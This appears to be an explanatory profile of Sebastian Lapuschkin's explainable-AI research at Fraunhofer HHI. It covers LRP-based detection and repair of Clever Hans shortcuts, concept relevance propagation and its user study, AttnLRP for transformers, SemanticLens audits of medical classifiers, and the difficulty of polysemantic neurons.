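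*Reveal to Revise* (2023) joined these steps into a loop. The user finds a weakness with SpRAy or concept-based visualisations, labels the affected pictures, computes the direction v and uses it to mark where the artefact lies in each picture. The user then corrects the network with a ClArC method or with further training that penalises relevance inside the marked area. Finally, the user tests the network on pictures with the artefact added, measures how much relevance the artefact still receives, and repeats the loop until no weakness turns up. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) shortens the laborious labelling step by using v from a first set of labelled pictures to search the rest for cases that people had missed.

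### How well this holds up

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, April 2026) compared five repair methods on synthetic and real images under much harsher conditions. Delzer and Bender kept the data scarce and the spurious correlation extremely strong, and left the same correlation in the validation images that researchers use to choose settings. These conditions are closer to those of a hospital with a few hundred scans than to those of ImageNet.

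Three of the methods use explanations: P-ClArC; a newer ClArC variant that penalises the network during training for responding to the artefact; and Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), which generates slightly altered pictures that would change the network's answer and adds them to the training data. The other two do not use explanations. Group DRO trains the network to do as well as possible on the group of pictures it classifies worst, and Deep Feature Reweighting retrains only the last layer on a small balanced set.

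The explanation-based methods generally did better, and CFKD improved the networks most consistently. This supports the idea behind Lapuschkin's work on repair, though CFKD is not a ClArC method. The study is also less independent than it looks, because both authors are in Müller's machine learning group at TU Berlin and Bender was first author of the 2023 paper that introduced CFKD.

The results for SpRAy were less favourable. Every method except CFKD needs to know which pictures contain the artefact, so Delzer and Bender ran each one twice, once with the true labels and once with labels from SpRAy. SpRAy worked poorly when the features were complex or when very few pictures broke the pattern. A repair depends most on those few pictures. With so few of them among the validation images, it was also hard to tell which settings, or which corrected network, were best. SpRAy's success with the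 horse tag, a small mark in a fixed place on a fifth of the pictures, does not carry over to such cases.

The problem has turned out to be wider than the 2019 paper showed. The image classifiers in that paper learned from labelled pictures, but many current systems build on unsupervised models, which learn from data without labels. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), a paper by colleagues of Lapuschkin, uses techniques based on LRP and reports that these models are widely affected too. A fault in one of them is a particular concern because many applications may build on it.

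*The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already shown the effect in one unsupervised task, spotting unusual items, although the later paper presents its own demonstration as the first. Every model in the 2020 study relied on the wrong features in at least some cases, each in a different way. Combining several models reduced the effect and improved the results.

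## What has the group worked on since, and what does he say explanations are for?

A heatmap leaves the viewer to guess what the network recognised in the highlighted part of a picture. Lapuschkin has raised this problem in several talks. The sharpest statement of it is in the abstract of his guest lecture on 27 November 2024, *XAI as a Tool Beyond Model Understanding* (MPI for Human Cognitive and Brain Sciences, 2024), which says that most current methods largely leave "the burden of (mis)interpreting their outputs to the user".

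Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, illustrated the problem with a network that estimates age from faces. The heatmaps for a small child, a young adult and an old person all highlighted the eyes, but the network had responded to large irises and round eyes in the child, and to heavy wrinkles and pronounced tear sacs in the old person. Heatmaps work well on ordinary photographs but are also uninformative when the viewer lacks the expertise to read the data, according to Fraunhofer HHI's *Human Understandable Explanations*.

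### One heatmap per concept

Concept relevance propagation (CRP) gives each concept its own heatmap. A layer of an image network consists of channels, groups of neurons that respond to the same pattern at different places in the picture. Ordinary LRP sends relevance back through all the channels at once and adds up the results. In CRP, the user picks one or more channels in a layer and blocks the rest:

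R_i = Σ_j (a_i w_ij / Σ_k a_k w_kj) · m_j · R_j

This is the basic LRP rule with one extra factor, m_j, which is 1 for neurons in the chosen channels and 0 for all others in that layer. The relevance that reaches the pixels shows where the concept lies, and its sum shows how much the concept contributed to the score.

In the small network used earlier to explain LRP, the basic rule gave the two inputs relevance scores of 5 and 0, as if the second had no effect. When relevance passes only through the first hidden neuron, the inputs receive 1 and 2. When it passes only through the second, they receive 4 and −2. The second input therefore counts in favour of the output through one neuron and equally against it through the other, and these contributions cancel in the ordinary heatmap.

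To find out what a channel responds to, the user searches a dataset for the pictures in which that channel had the most relevance, and crops them to the relevant part. Researchers had usually picked the pictures that activate a channel most strongly, but Achtibat and colleagues objected that a channel can be very active without helping the prediction. In one VGG-16 network, several channels responded to the buttons of both laptops and remote controls. For "remote control", the channels for round buttons received positive relevance and a channel for keyboard layouts received negative relevance, while for "laptop" the pattern was almost the reverse.

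On a photograph of a northern flicker, a woodpecker, an ordinary heatmap highlighted the head, with its black eye and red stripe. CRP separated "red spot" and "black eyes" on the head from "dots" on the body, and the dots mattered most. The researchers chose these names based on what they saw in the example pictures, so people still have to do some of the interpretation.

The team also used CRP to look for Clever Hans features. In an ImageNet picture of a safe, the heatmap highlighted a watermark across the middle, and the example pictures showed that the channels involved responded to white strokes in writing. Switching off the 20 most relevant channels one after another showed that the watermark had helped the prediction but had not decided it. The researchers then searched for other classes that relied on one of these channels, number 361, and found similar watermarks in pictures of whistles,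 mops, screws and can openers. The channel also responded to a puma's whiskers and to spider webs, so deleting it could damage predictions that were right for good reasons.

### A test with users

Achtibat and colleagues also tested whether people can use these explanations. They trained two image classifiers, one of which had learned to rely on a thick black border around the picture. Non-expert participants saw an explanation and judged whether the border had influenced the prediction. CRP was significantly more accurate than all four alternatives, which included plain LRP. The results for three of the five methods show the range:

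| Explanation | Recognised the border's influence | Correctly ruled it out |
|---|---|---|
| CRP with example pictures | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated Gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

Grad-CAM draws a coarse heatmap from a late layer of the network, and Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank picture to the real one. Guessing would give 50 percent in both columns. Participants who saw Integrated Gradients scored close to that, yet reported the highest confidence, about 77 percent. Participants rated CRP the least clear of the five methods, perhaps because it gave them more to take in.

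This is better evidence than a gallery of selected heatmaps. But even with CRP, participants wrongly blamed the border more than a quarter of the time. They also knew in advance which fault to look for, which an auditor often does not. The study supports using CRP to check for a suspected fault, but not yet to help non-experts discover an unknown one.

Researchers have since applied CRP to tasks other than classifying photographs. The group used it on models that locate objects and found concepts that focus on the background, according to Fraunhofer HHI's *concept relevance propagation*. In an application that Fraunhofer HHI described in 2025, researchers compared the concepts of a network that detects Alzheimer's disease in MRI data with the brain regions that doctors associate with the disease.

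### LRP for transformers

In its 4 October 2023 press release about CRP, Fraunhofer HHI (2023) quoted Lapuschkin as "very excited" to apply the method to large language models like ChatGPT. LRP first needed new rules for these models, which are transformers. They split text into tokens (words or parts of words) and use attention layers to pass information between them.

An attention layer computes a score for each pair of tokens. A function called softmax turns one token's scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The layer then multiplies each token's "value", a list of numbers, by its weight and adds up the results.

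The basic LRP rule assumes that a layer multiplies its input by weights that training has fixed. In an attention layer, both factors come from the input, so both should receive relevance. Softmax adds another problem because it gives each of N tokens a weight of 1/N even when every score is zero, so part of its output does not come from any score. Earlier versions of LRP forced all the relevance back onto the scores, which can be numerically unstable. CP-LRP, from a 2022 paper that Montavon and Müller co-wrote, avoids this instability by stopping relevance at the softmax, but then the scores receive none.

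Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, derived new rules from deep Taylor decomposition. Lapuschkin and Samek were the last authors. The rule for softmax is

R_i = x_i (R′_i − s_i Σ_j R′_j),

where x_i is a score, s_i is the resulting weight and R′ is the relevance that the weights already have. Take two scores of 1 and 0, which softmax turns into weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If the first weight has a relevance of 1 and the second has none, the first score receives 1 × (1 − 0.73) = 0.27 and the second receives 0. The remaining 0.73 goes to a bias term, which stands for the part of the output that the scores do not explain.

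For the product of weights and values, AttnLRP first divides relevance among the terms that are summed, as the epsilon rule does, and then splits each term's share equally between its two factors. For example, if a weight of 0.75 is multiplied by a value of 4 and the resulting term has a relevance of 3, each factor receives 1.5. In a transformer's normalisation layers, which rescale the activations, AttnLRP passes relevance through unchanged, because a straightforward Taylor expansion could lose about 99 percent of it.

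The team ran a perturbation test twice, once starting with the most relevant parts of the input and once with the least relevant, and measured the area between the two curves. A larger area means the explanation ranked the parts better, and a random ranking scores about zero.

| Method | Vision transformer, ImageNet | LLaMA 2, film reviews | LLaMA 2, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input × gradient | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
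| Attention rollout with gradients | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 |
| CP-LRP, original version | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| CP-LRP with γ rule | 6.06 | – | – |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 |

Attention rollout combines the attention weights of successive layers. AttnLRP has the best score in every column, but on images most of the gain comes from the γ rule, an older LRP rule that reduces noise by favouring positive contributions. The γ rule raised CP-LRP's score from 2.53 to 6.06, and the new attention rules added only 0.13. The γ rule needs tuning for each vision transformer. The new rules made a clearer difference on language models.

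AttnLRP's lead over CP-LRP was widest on Mixtral 8x7b, a language model with additional softmax functions that determine which parts of the network are used. In a question-answering test, the token AttnLRP ranked most relevant was inside the correct answer 96 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for CP-LRP. Another method, AtMan, matched the full extent of the answer better than AttnLRP, with an overlap of 0.83 against 0.72.

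AttnLRP also takes little compute. It needs two forward passes and one backward pass for a text of any length if the program recomputes activations to save memory. A method that removes tokens one at a time uses less memory but needs a forward pass for each token, or 1,000 passes for 1,000 tokens.

AttnLRP also assigns relevance to neurons inside the model, so it can identify ones worth changing. Phi-1.5, a small language model, completed a sentence about where ice bears live with "Arctic". The team traced this to a neuron that responds to texts about cold. When they switched it off and strongly amplified a neuron for sweets, the model placed the bears in a candy store. This shows that the sweets neuron can steer the output, but it is weak evidence about the cold neuron because the team changed both at once.

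Researchers outside the group have found gaps in LRP for transformers. The 2025 paper *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* examines where LRP disagrees with the effect of leaving inputs out. *Revisiting LRP* argues that existing versions ignore positional encoding, the signal that gives a transformer each token's position. As a result, it argues, they break conservation and miss any relevance that belongs to word order or structure.

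### Searching a network for concepts

With CRP, someone still has to look at example pictures for each channel, which is impractical for a network with thousands of channels. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025), Dreyer, Berend and colleagues automated much of this work using a second model. In most experiments they used CLIP, which has learned from pictures and captions to represent both as vectors, so that the vector for a picture of a dog is close to the vector for the word "dog".

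SemanticLens collects the pictures that activate a neuron most strongly, about 30 in the ImageNet experiments, and crops them with CRP. The team had gone back to choosing pictures by activation, which the CRP paper had criticised. CLIP turns each crop into a vector, and the average of these vectors represents the neuron. CRP then measures how relevant each neuron is to a prediction. The team had no version of CRP for vision transformers, so they used an approximation.

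SemanticLens lets users search the network by typing a word. It compares the word's vector with each neuron's vector by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, and subtracts the neuron's similarity to an empty text. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a search for "person" found a neuron for dark skin, which the network also used to recognise steel drums. The network relied partly on palm trees, carts and Indian people to recognise an ox. When the team generated pictures that contained all three but no ox, "ox" was still among the network's top five predictions for more than half of them. In each of the 26 other classes the team checked, at least one relevant neuron did not match a valid concept.

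The medical test used a VGG-16 network trained to recognise melanoma, a skin cancer, in close-up photographs. Dermatologists follow the ABCDE rule, which means they look for asymmetry, an irregular border, colour, diameter and change over time. Dreyer and colleagues listed concepts that fit the rule and features that should not matter, then used a version of CLIP trained on skin pictures to compare both lists with the network's neurons.

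Some neurons matched real signs of melanoma, such as a blue-white veil or irregular streaks. Others responded to red skin, blue plasters and rulers. Red skin and plasters counted strongly towards "not melanoma", while rulers counted slightly more towards "melanoma". A patient's plaster could therefore lead the network to classify a dangerous lesion as harmless.

The team tried repairing the network either by removing 40 of the 512 neurons in its second-to-last layer or by retraining it after discarding affected pictures and pasting artefacts at random onto others. Both improved accuracy on clean pictures, which for melanoma rose from 71.4 to 72.8 percent. But when the researchers tinted pictures red, the network with the neurons removed still lost more than 20 percentage points of accuracy on harmless lesions. Only retraining made the network much less sensitive to the tint. Red skin evidently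 affected the answer through more than the labelled neurons, so a list of suspicious neurons is a good starting point for a repair but doesn't reliably show what to delete.

When the journal version was about to appear in August 2025, Fraunhofer HHI (2025) described SemanticLens as working without human intervention. It does compute the vectors that way, but in an audit a person has to decide which concepts are valid and inspect the neurons that match nothing on the list.

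### Neurons with several meanings

Concept-based explanation depends on parts of the network matching patterns that people can name, and often they don't. Channel 361 responds to watermarks, whiskers and spider webs, so no single name fits it well. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. SemanticLens has trouble with them because averaging pictures of unrelated things gives a vector that may represent none of them well. VGG-16, the type of network in the melanoma test, contains several such neurons, and neurons in vision transformers tend to be less clear than those in convolutional networks such as ResNet.

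Dreyer and colleagues accept that their method, SemanticLens, depends on how interpretable the neurons are, so they looked for ways to measure and improve this. They defined scores for how clear a neuron's theme is and whether it has more than one. The scores' correlations with the judgements of more than 200 online participants were above 0.74. Training a network with a penalty on its activations gave more specific neurons with fewer meanings. SemanticLens can also work with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations as a set of features, most of which are inactive at any one time.

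Recent papers from the group address the same difficulty. Fraunhofer HHI lists among its 2025 publications *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, on separating concepts with correlated representations, and *Navigating Neural Space*, on concept directions that don't point where they should. Lapuschkin is a co-author of the first and last author of the second. ClArC uses a concept direction, v, to repair Clever Hans predictors, so an inaccurate direction would make the repair inaccurate. He is also fifth of seven authors on *ASIDE*, a 2025 workshop paper about building language models that keep instructions separate from data, which concerns design more than explanation.

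Other researchers object to explaining finished black boxes and would replace them with models that are interpretable from the start. Achtibat and colleagues replied in the CRP paper that such models need special architectures, training or labelled data, and do not help explain the ordinary networks already in wide use. This is a good argument for having tools like CRP, but it is much weaker where a hospital or public authority can still choose its model. The SemanticLens paper lists the question of whether to use interpretable models instead among the possible limitations of its approach.

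### What he says explanations are for

Lapuschkin's public statements, mostly talk abstracts and a press quotation, are short but consistent. I-AIDA's notice for his online talk of 27 September 2022, *Towards Actionable XAI*, describes explainable AI as slowly leaving its infancy and moving "towards human-aligned explanations". He has since presented concept-based methods as the way to achieve this. In the October 2023 press release, he described CRP as moving the explanation from the pixels to the concepts in the network's higher layers.

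He also wants explanations to lead to changes in the model. His June 2023 talk for Universität Bremen was about using XAI to "understand, debug and improve" machine learning models, and four months later he said that CRP offered new ways of "investigating, testing and improving" them. He was one of five researchers behind a track called "Debugging and improving models with XAI" at the July 2025 XAI conference in Istanbul, according to BIFOLD's *XAI 2025* (2025). The group has the same aim. Fraunhofer HHI's *Research Topics* describes the group as putting XAI to use "beyond mere visualization".

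By November 2024 he was also considering how much of the work people must do and how much a program can take over, which was to be the focus of the guest lecture. The two aims conflict here, because a person who checks every concept will understand more of the model but cannot keep up with a large one. In July 2025, Samek made the better-known forecast that explanations will become an interactive part of how people work with AI.

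Lapuschkin does not appear to have commented publicly in his own name on the wider risks of AI or its regulation, but the SemanticLens paper, which he co-wrote, cites the EU AI Act as a reason to make models transparent.
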